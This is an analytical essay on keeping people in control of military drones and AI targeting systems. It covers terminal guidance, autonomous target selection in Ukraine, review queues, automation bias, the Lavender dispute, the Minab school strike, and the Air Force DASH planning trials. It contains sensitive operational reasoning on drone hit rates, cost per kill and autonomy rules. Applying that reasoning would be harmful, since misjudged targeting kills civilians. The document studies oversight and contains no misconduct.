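The usual way to counter jamming is terminal guidance, software that lets a drone like the Archer finish an attack on a target its pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 25 metres a second, the drone flies without a pilot for 4 to 40 seconds. Some Russian Geran drones also have terminal guidance, according to the Kyiv Independent.

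CSIS found that this raises the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in reporting large gains. Even if the true gain is half as large, few armies would give it up.

Terminal guidance prevents the operator from calling off an attack in its last seconds, but a person has still looked at the target and approved the attack. This weakens Carey's claim that jamming has ended human approval, although he is right that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres before impact.

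The risk grows with the time since a person last checked the target. Suppose people come near a target once every ten minutes on average. The chance that somebody has arrived is then about 3 percent after 20 seconds and 6 percent after 40, by the formula used earlier for civilians entering a map cell. A drone flying 200 kilometres alone at 50 metres a second takes 67 minutes, and by then somebody has almost certainly arrived. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries about flights of this length because an error on the way could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

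### When the machine chooses

Letting software search for and pick a target without a person is a much bigger step. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the case. Operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software was to choose what to hit there, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

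Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the drone's wreckage found no antenna for remote control, but they found a small Nvidia computer and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack. Nvidia confirmed what the computer was, but not what it did in flight.

Jamming may explain why the drone had no radio, but speed doesn't explain why nobody approved the final target. A petrol station doesn't move, so the people who chose it had as much time as they wanted to consider who might be there. Air defence officials in the city said Russia had used civilian sites for these tests, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*. A human pilot with the same orders could have killed the same three people, but a pilot watching the video would have had a chance to see them and turn away.

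Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had also spent several months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, without civilian casualties. An older claim is less well supported. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

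These still look like exceptions. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. That research predates the tests that became public in 2026, and the practice may be spreading. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now select targets without an operator, though it is unclear whether the drones over Kyiv did so.

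The front in Ukraine makes it harder for machines to select targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, small groups of Russian soldiers slip past Ukrainian strongpoints and dig in behind them, so the two sides' positions are mixed. A drone therefore cannot safely treat everyone east of a line as an enemy. Map-based limits are also less effective there, because they work best where each side holds its own ground.

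### Control by cable

A drone can avoid jamming altogether by unspooling a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. The pilot can then see the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Human control through the last seconds is therefore feasible on a large scale, even under heavy jamming.

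A fibre-optic cable can also give the pilot more time. Russian forces leave fibre-optic "sleeper" drones on the ground beside supply roads and activate them when a possible target approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A pilot who has watched a road for two hours may be able to tell trucks carrying ammunition from those carrying vegetables.

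The price of fibre-optic cable is a growing obstacle. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, The Kyiv Independent reports, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2026) links the rise to demand from the AI industry for the same cable. A terminal guidance module costs only $50 to $100, according to The Decoder.

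These prices give a rough cost for each hit. The table uses the midpoints of CSIS's ranges and assumes that a drone on a cable hits as often as one with terminal guidance.

| Type of drone | Cost of one drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, flown by hand | $350 | 15% | $2,330 |
| Radio with terminal guidance | $425 | 75% | $570 |
| Cable at the old price | $650 | 75% | $870 |
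| Cable at the new price | $2,850 | 75% | $3,800 |

Keeping a pilot in control until impact cost about $300 more per hit than letting software finish the attack at the old price, and costs over $3,200 more at the new one. Shorter spools are cheaper, so the difference is often smaller. An army can easily afford the extra cost to destroy a tank, but may not want to pay it thousands of times a month to attack one or two soldiers.

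### Robots without infantry

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had taken a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, for the first time in the war. The Russian soldiers surrendered, and Ukraine had no losses. Officials did not say where this happened, and nobody could verify it independently, according to Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026). A larger attack may have followed near Lyman on 28 October. Russian channels described 28 Ukrainian ground robots, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. They also claimed that Russian drones had stopped the robots. As of 6 November the Ukrainian command had confirmed neither the number nor the result, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

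The best-documented use of ground robots is carrying supplies. Ukraine's defence ministry has recorded nearly 168,000 supply missions since it added a tracking tool to its battle-management software. In Operation Vivaldi, also near Lyman, heavy drones dropped explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. London Loves Business' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines* describes how Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent robots ahead to scout, attack and clear routes, and soldiers followed.

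CSIS found that people drove the ground robots by remote control in a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, so such operations don't prove that software can already run an attack. A driver sees through a camera close to the ground, and usually needs someone else to watch from above with a drone. If the 28 robots near Lyman each had one driver, the attack used at least 28 people plus the drone crews, far more than the three supervisors of the 400-robot force.

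Carey notes that Ukraine wants fewer operators to supervise more aircraft, but its results still depend heavily on individual pilots. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. These operations have removed soldiers from the most dangerous ground, but people still take part in decisions about the use of force. The operations provide little evidence of how an AI command system would perform.

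### Defence against missiles and drones

Speed is a much better reason for autonomy in defence than in attack. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself. At two kilometres, a missile flying at 270 metres a second is about seven seconds from the ship, so the crew have to decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic.

Defensive weapons can fire automatically at incoming missiles with some confidence because radar can measure size, speed and altitude, and almost nothing but a missile is that small, fast and low. A missile also has no crew. Targets are harder to identify at longer range, where airliners may be present. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were acting in self-defence when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. "Defensive" is therefore too broad a category for deciding what a machine may do alone. It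 is safer to allow automatic fire only at objects whose speed, size and course rule out nearly everything harmless.

Attack drones often pass this test too. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. *Human vs Machine* argues that when many drones come at once, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire within set rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a category for weapons that select and attack targets under an operator's supervision in urgent defence.

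A mistake in this kind of defence often wastes ammunition rather than killing someone. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that when Russia sent decoy drones into Polish airspace in autumn 2025, the defenders used rockets that cost $1.2 million each. But wreckage falls on whatever is below, so automatic fire is riskier over a city than over the sea.

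Earlier detection can give people time to take more part in the decision. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. A drone flying from that distance straight at a microphone at 50 metres a second arrives in 96 seconds. Its sound takes 14 seconds to reach the microphone and the report takes up to 12 more, which leaves at least 70 seconds. If another microphone stands 50 kilometres further up the route, the defenders have over a quarter of an hour. At about $500 a station, this is a cheap way to gain time, though hundreds of drones in one night could still require more decisions than people can handle.

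An army may also describe bombing a drone pilot's house as defence. The pilot is a real threat, and destroying the house they are operating from could stop dozens of attacks. But the house isn't moving, families may live next door, and radar can't show who is inside. Software that can safely shoot down a drone has no special ability to judge whether to attack its pilot.

### What it costs to win time back

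Distance can give people more time to approve a robot's actions. If robots stay 10 kilometres from the enemy's drone crews instead of two, a drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 400 seconds to reach them instead of 80. But the force then gives up eight kilometres of ground, which it may have trouble watching. People can also move back while the robots stay forward. The Snake Island Institute reported Ukraine's first remote interception of a drone from 500 kilometres away in March 2026. Russian forces hunt drone operators, but an operator in a distant office can take an extra minute without fear of being killed. However, the signal then passes through more equipment that an enemy can attack.

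Relay drones maintain the radio link by flying high enough to send signals over hills and trees. If 30 of the force's 300 aerial robots relay signals, a tenth fewer are available for scouting and attack. A relay's transmissions also help an enemy find it, and its loss can cut off many robots at once. The AI command system would need to keep spare relays in the air at the times when the commander most wants those drones for other tasks.

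Oktenli's compulsory delay does little harm when the target is a bridge or a fuel depot, which will still be there five minutes later. A truck driving at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds, which may be enough to reach a wood or a village. A drone that can fly for 20 minutes also uses a quarter of its battery if it circles for five, and enemy gunners have longer to shoot at it. An army could set the delay by type of target, with several minutes for buildings, perhaps 30 seconds for moving vehicles and none for incoming missiles.

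Making drones abort when they lose contact sacrifices the most attacks in heavy jamming, as with the drones that Secret's unit keeps circling. An army can lose fewer attacks if the rule depends on when a person last approved the target. For example, a drone that loses contact might finish its attack if someone chose the target within the past 20 seconds, and otherwise turn back. Suppose jamming cuts off 10 of every 20 drones, seven of them less than 500 metres from a target that a pilot has just chosen. The army then loses three attacks instead of ten. In the other seven, it accepts the small chance that somebody walks up to the target after the video cuts out.

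## How many robots one person can supervise and how many errors people catch

A supervisor with enough time and a working radio link can still run out of attention. Engineers call the number of robots one person can direct before performance falls the fan-out, and they estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before it needs help. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to help it. While one robot works alone, the person can help NT ÷ IT others, so

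fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot works alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can direct 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 robots.

This assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. In practice the robot waits while the operator finishes with another one, notices the alert and works out what the robot was doing. Another version of the formula adds this waiting time (WT):

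fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Thirty seconds of waiting cuts the number of robots one person can supervise (the fan-out) from 10 to 5.5. A display that helps the operator catch up in five seconds may therefore be more useful than a robot that needs slightly less help.

For three supervisors to direct 400 robots individually, each would need a fan-out of 133. Even with no waiting, every robot would have to work alone for about 66 minutes between interactions, but each robot in this force gets a new task every 12 minutes. The supervisors would therefore have to give orders to groups and let the software choose the robots.

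The formula also works badly when many robots need help at the same time. Barnes, Chen and Hill warn in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Humans and Autonomy* (2017) that neglect and interaction times are useful only if people can predict when they will have to pay attention, which combat often prevents. One person can handle the ten robots in the first example if the robots need help one at a time. If jamming hits all ten at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes for help.

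### One commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which held six field exercises at military urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days the team had roughly 80 to 90 working drones and ground robots, plus simulated ones that the commander directed in the same way.

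The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town from above, and could not see the real town directly. The team had written mission plans beforehand, and the commander decided when to start each phase. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building, and let the software pick nearby robots with the right cameras. The robots found their own routes, so a few choices could start dozens of them moving.

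Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score out of 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377, or about 3 percent, were that high. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

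IEEE Spectrum's later account of this result emphasises that the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time, while *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, emphasises that their workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both are right, because the overload came in bursts. On 16 November, with visitors watching, one commander launched most of the swarm at once. Robots blocked each other's paths, and the commander issued extra orders to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the blockage themselves. During this 35-minute period, 16 percent of the workload scores showed overload.

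The longest burst came soon afterwards and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to find out which robots still worked and which needed new batteries. In the 400-robot force, three or four proposals to attack would arrive in that time. More might arrive in a real battle, since the events that overload a supervisor also tend to produce targets.

The researchers measured how hard the commanders worked, not how many of the software's mistakes they caught. The exercise also did not test whether a commander would notice a bad target. Printed square codes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read each code and the robot looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a man with a long object was carrying a rifle or a shovel.

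The conditions were also favourable. Both commanders had spent four years on the team that developed the system and had used its interface for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and handled radio messages. The commander did nearly everything by eye, but the researchers had to estimate visual workload from a model because the headset left no room for their eye tracker. No enemy was jamming the network, yet failures disrupted the first hour and a half of one shift. The study is good evidence that a very experienced person can direct about a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, but it has little bearing on how many attacks that person could judge.

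### When robots join or drop out

Battles add another difficulty, because the number of robots keeps changing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. They also rated their workload.

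Accuracy hardly changed when a clip had two or four more drones than the one before. An increase of eight or more made people less accurate, and a decrease of that size made them more accurate. After a small decrease, people still found the work harder than when the number had been low all along.

Hunt and colleagues tested monitoring rather than decisions about attacks, and they acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically. But sudden changes of this size would be common in the 400-robot force. When a relay drone fails, dozens of robots may disappear from a supervisor's screen, and when the link returns, they all reappear with reports and questions. The interface could bring them back a few at a time, starting with those closest to an attack.

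Hunt and colleagues say that there is no universal limit on how many robots one person can supervise, because it depends on the task, the interface and how the robots behave. In ten minutes, one person might send 200 drones to photograph a forest but be able to judge only one strike. For attacks, how much one person can supervise depends much more on the number of decisions than on the number of robots.

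### How long a proposal waits

The AI command system in the example proposes 60 attacks an hour. If a person must approve every proposal and each review takes 90 seconds on average, an hour's proposals take 90 minutes to review, so a single reviewer would fall further behind every hour.

Two reviewers can keep up if they do nothing else. Each receives 30 proposals an hour and can review 40. If λ is the number that arrive at one reviewer each hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle, the average time from proposal to decision is

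T = 1/(μ − λ).

With two reviewers, T is 1/(40 − 30) of an hour, or 6 minutes. With three, each receives 20 proposals, and T falls to 1/(40 − 20) of an hour, or 3 minutes. Both times include the review itself.

These results depend on several assumptions. Proposals arrive at random (a Poisson process), and most reviews are short while a few are long (an exponential distribution). The software assigns each proposal to a reviewer at random, and each reviewer handles proposals in order of arrival. Nobody takes a break, and no target disappears while its proposal waits for review. If proposals came in clusters, as they probably would when a column of vehicles drove into view, the waits would be longer.

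An army can shorten the waits without hiring anyone by having the reviewers share one queue, so that nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog.

| Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average time, separate queues | Average time, one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 75% | 6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 3 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

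The disadvantage of sharing is that a reviewer who has watched one valley all morning may have to judge an attack in another. A good compromise would be to send each proposal first to the reviewer who knows the area, and to a colleague only if that reviewer is busy.

Waits also vary widely around the average. With three reviewers and separate queues, about 28 percent of decisions come within a minute, and 14 percent take more than six minutes. A tank that will be back under the trees in a minute would usually escape. A parked truck would still be there after six minutes, but the picture that led to the proposal would be out of date, so the reviewer would need a new one.

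Reviewers need spare time because a fully occupied team falls further and further behind when cases arrive at random. Under Asaro's principle, the three supervisors had four and a half minutes for each of 40 cases an hour, but only if they never stopped working. If they spent 70 percent of their time on reviews, they would have about three minutes for each case.

Reviewing ten times as many proposals, or 600 an hour, at 90 seconds each would take 900 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 15 people completely. If reviewers are to be busy only 70 percent of the time, the army needs 15 ÷ 0.7 = 21.4, so 22 on duty, or 66 to cover three eight-hour shifts. If the proposals came from a force of 4,000 robots, each reviewer on duty would cover about 180 of them. An army that can transport, charge and repair 4,000 robots can probably find 66 reviewers. If a proper review takes four and a half minutes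 instead of 90 seconds, the army needs 65 reviewers on duty and nearly 200 in all, which is expensive but not absurd. A shortage of people is therefore a weak reason to abandon human approval of attacks, at least for targets that stay put long enough to be reviewed.

### Whether people follow bad advice

A review prevents a wrong attack only if the reviewer notices the error. People can fail by trusting a machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion).

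*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how 9,000 adults from nine countries used advice to identify aircraft. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still going on.

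People changed their answers more often when they thought the adviser was well tested. People with a little familiarity with AI can apparently be more prone to automation bias than people with a lot, a pattern that resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Few participants were very familiar with AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions about it correctly.

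In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was.

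The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In about 45 percent of trials in each group, the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than suspicious of the AI. Still, the result suggests that whatever makes cadets less gullible doesn't help them recognise when the AI is right.

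The 8.3 percent figure probably understates how often reviewers would let an AI's mistakes through in battle. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but a supervisor usually sees the machine's proposal first. The figure also counts only people who switched to a wrong answer, not those who made the same mistake as the AI from the start. Such shared mistakes may be common when both are looking at the same blurred picture.

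Kahn and colleagues also cite the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In Singer's account, the crew trusted a misleading symbol on its display. Because the two accounts differ on what the crew saw, the disaster is poor evidence for either algorithm aversion or automation bias.

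### The Patriot shootdowns

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are clearer examples of people accepting a machine's mistake. In March, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The operators believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. In April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after its computer misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

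The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* cites, attributed the accident only partly to the operators. Their computer used very broad criteria for identifying that kind of missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked full communications with other units that might have recognised the aircraft. The operators' training had also prepared them to react quickly to what the computer displayed.

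If an army trains people to fire when the computer reports a missile, psychological bias only partly explains why they act on a false report. Kahn and colleagues likewise blame senior commanders, rather than the operator's bias, when procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A more confident supervisor might have refused to fire on the Tornado, but a second source of information would have helped far more.

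### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that searches data on people in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had used it. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

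The Israeli military denied this. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required in a target.

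The officers' account is that hasty reviewers let errors through. The other account is that commanders had already decided how much uncertainty to accept, so even a careful reviewer applying their standard would approve people who later turned out not to be fighters. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers refused approval could show which account is closer to the truth. The distinction also matters for an AI command system, because longer reviews won't raise a low standard of evidence.

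### Review of targets in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It included Anthropic's Claude model, which ranked targets by importance.

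The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. The most detailed account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what they said about the data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

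The officials also said the review was weak. The order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets, and the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same report. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

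In an earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) quotes former officers and others who instead blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years. Reviewers would normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

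The two accounts are compatible. People made the original error in the database, and the software passed it on quickly. Some people who might have caught it apparently assumed the software would warn them. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Their experiment could not test for such errors because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

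Nobody has shown that an AI decided to attack the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to strike. Members of Congress asked in March whether a person had verified the target, and by late October the public still had no official answer. Somebody may well have approved the strike without anybody checking what the building was.

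A superficial review of 1,000 targets, at 90 seconds each, would take 25 hours, or about one eight-hour day for three people. A reviewer who looked at the same outdated entry for 90 seconds would have approved the school as a target, and so would a second reviewer. A more thorough check, comparing images from several years and searching the internet, might have taken an hour. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 125 people.

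The United States could surely have found people to check the results. Before the war, a unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. The army could have used some of the labour it saved for checking. It would not have had to hurry, because the building had been a school for years.

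### What a reviewer stops

If 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the wrong ones blocks 30 and lets 20 through. If the reviewer also mistakenly blocks 4 percent of the 950 good attacks, which is 38, the force carries out 932 attacks. In this example, review lowers the share of attacks that are wrong from one in 20 to about one in 47.

If the software improves so that only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, an equally accurate reviewer stops 6 of those 10 and about 40 of the 990 good attacks.

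| | 50 wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 10 wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 10 wrong, reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks stopped | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong attacks carried out | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Good attacks blocked | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Good attacks blocked for each wrong one stopped | 1.3 | 6.6 | 13 |

The last column is included because people tend to become less careful when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation's accuracy was constantly very high than when it varied. Better software may therefore leave fewer errors but make each one harder for people to catch.

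Whether the review is worth having depends on what the errors do. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good attacks that the reviewer blocks, the review does more good than harm when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × V,

where H is the harm of a wrong attack and V is the value of a good one. With 50 errors, H has to be more than 1.3 times V. With 10 errors it has to be more than 6.6 times V, and if the reviewer becomes careless, more than 13 times. Most people would accept even the last figure where wrong attacks kill families.

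The calculation counts every blocked attack as lost. In practice, a drone may be able to take another picture and propose the attack again five minutes later, in which case a mistaken refusal does less harm. When only 10 proposals are wrong, about 40 of the reviewer's 46 refusals are mistaken. A superior who sees that record may tell the reviewer to stop interfering, even though the other six refusals may have saved many lives.

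### Training, staffing and better displays

Reviewers can get better at this work, and the West Point results suggest that training may help. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for differences in background and skill at the task. But the army selects its cadets, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the public, so the comparison can't prove that training made the difference. It also doesn't measure how an officer performs after six hours of approving attacks.

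Armies could train reviewers on the job by adding fake proposals that contain known errors. Suppose staff mix 40 fakes with 1,000 real proposals, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewers then face 50 errors instead of 10, which gives them more reason to stay alert, and the extra reviews take one hour in total. The system must prevent anyone from firing on a fake. If the reviewers stop 24 of the 40, their commander learns that they catch about 60 percent of such errors, though 40 fakes give only a rough estimate. The fakes must also resemble the software's real mistakes, because a test with a tractor labelled as a tank would not show whether reviewers could spot a school that the database lists as a barracks.

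A second reviewer helps most with errors that people miss through inattention. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, or 42 of the 50 wrong attacks. If either can refuse an attack, they also block about 74 good ones. Giving the second person a different task would often be better. For example, a colleague with more time and better pictures could spend five minutes on each of the 68 attacks that the first reviewer refused, and release most of the 38 good ones among them. At 60 proposals an hour, this would take about a third of that colleague's time.

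A second reviewer who relies on the same wrong database adds little, so the army should test whether reviewers can catch errors in the data as well as in the software's reasoning.

Kahn and colleagues report that the best display designs encourage people to think critically and check the machine's output independently. A reviewer might first see the picture without a label, mark what it seems to contain, and then see what the software proposes. The display should also show when each important fact was last checked, so that a building checked in 2016 stands out from one checked yesterday. Reviewing this way takes longer, so it would make the most sense for targets near civilians.

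Barnes and colleagues describe army experiments in which operators supervised a convoy while a software agent suggested route changes. Short explanations helped the operators reject bad suggestions, but superfluous information made them perform worse. A reviewer may therefore find a short note such as "Matched on the tube; no view of the rear; picture nine minutes old" more useful than a page of probabilities.

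Human supervision had a modest success in an underground robot competition described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). A team designed its robots to send reports to DARPA by a rigid process, with very little human involvement. At the first event, the one human supervisor noticed that some robots were reporting objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type, and the team concluded that a quick intervention could help in some situations. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but small improvements to the interface brought it back down. The supervisor could catch errors because people had access to the reports and enough time to question them.

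Software can also check targets. Hindustan Times reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks make sense because a program can compare thousands of old and new satellite images without the lapses in attention that affect people. But some staff had reportedly already assumed that Maven would catch outdated intelligence. Armies would have to tell reviewers which errors the new tools check for, and keep testing whether people still look for the rest.

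Reviewers also need to be allowed to take their time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Longo (2026) similarly warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drones in disaster relief, that operators may keep formal responsibility and much of the blame while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

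A commander can protect that chance by limiting how many proposals the AI command system may send. Three reviewers who need 90 seconds for each case and spend 70 percent of their time reviewing can handle 84 cases an hour. If the software finds 200 possible targets in an hour, it should rank them, send the top 84, and hold back the rest. If a proposal expires, the force should not attack. The commander can use the results from the fake proposals to adjust the limit. If reviewers catch most wrong tanks in 90 seconds but hardly any wrong buildings, buildings need longer reviews with better information, even if the force attacks fewer of them.

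## How well machine command performs and whether it escalates

Human review of an AI command system's proposals matters less when the system makes fewer mistakes. Most of the public evidence on how well such systems plan comes from the US Air Force, which has been testing them against its own officers in Las Vegas since April 2025, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first experiment, in which developers spent two weeks building prototype tools alongside military operators. The Air Force later claimed that the tools had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

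### Plans in eight seconds

The DASH 2 experiment, held in the summer of 2025, tested tools for choosing a weapon for each target. Six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews do the task unaided, then built tools to help them. At the end, crews with a tool competed against crews without one. People working by hand produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

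Estimates of the gain in speed differ widely. Breaking Defense counted plans per second and got a factor of 400. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations "16-fold faster". The lower figure may include work that the higher one leaves out, such as reading the plans.

People still need to check the machine's plans. Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the programme with no connection to the AI model of that name, said that some of the plans contained subtle mistakes and would not have worked. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a weapon with an infrared sensor, assigned in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to do better, but wanted a person to keep checking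 the plans and making the decision.

The official account says the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". That can be true despite the software's errors, because the crews made mistakes too. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

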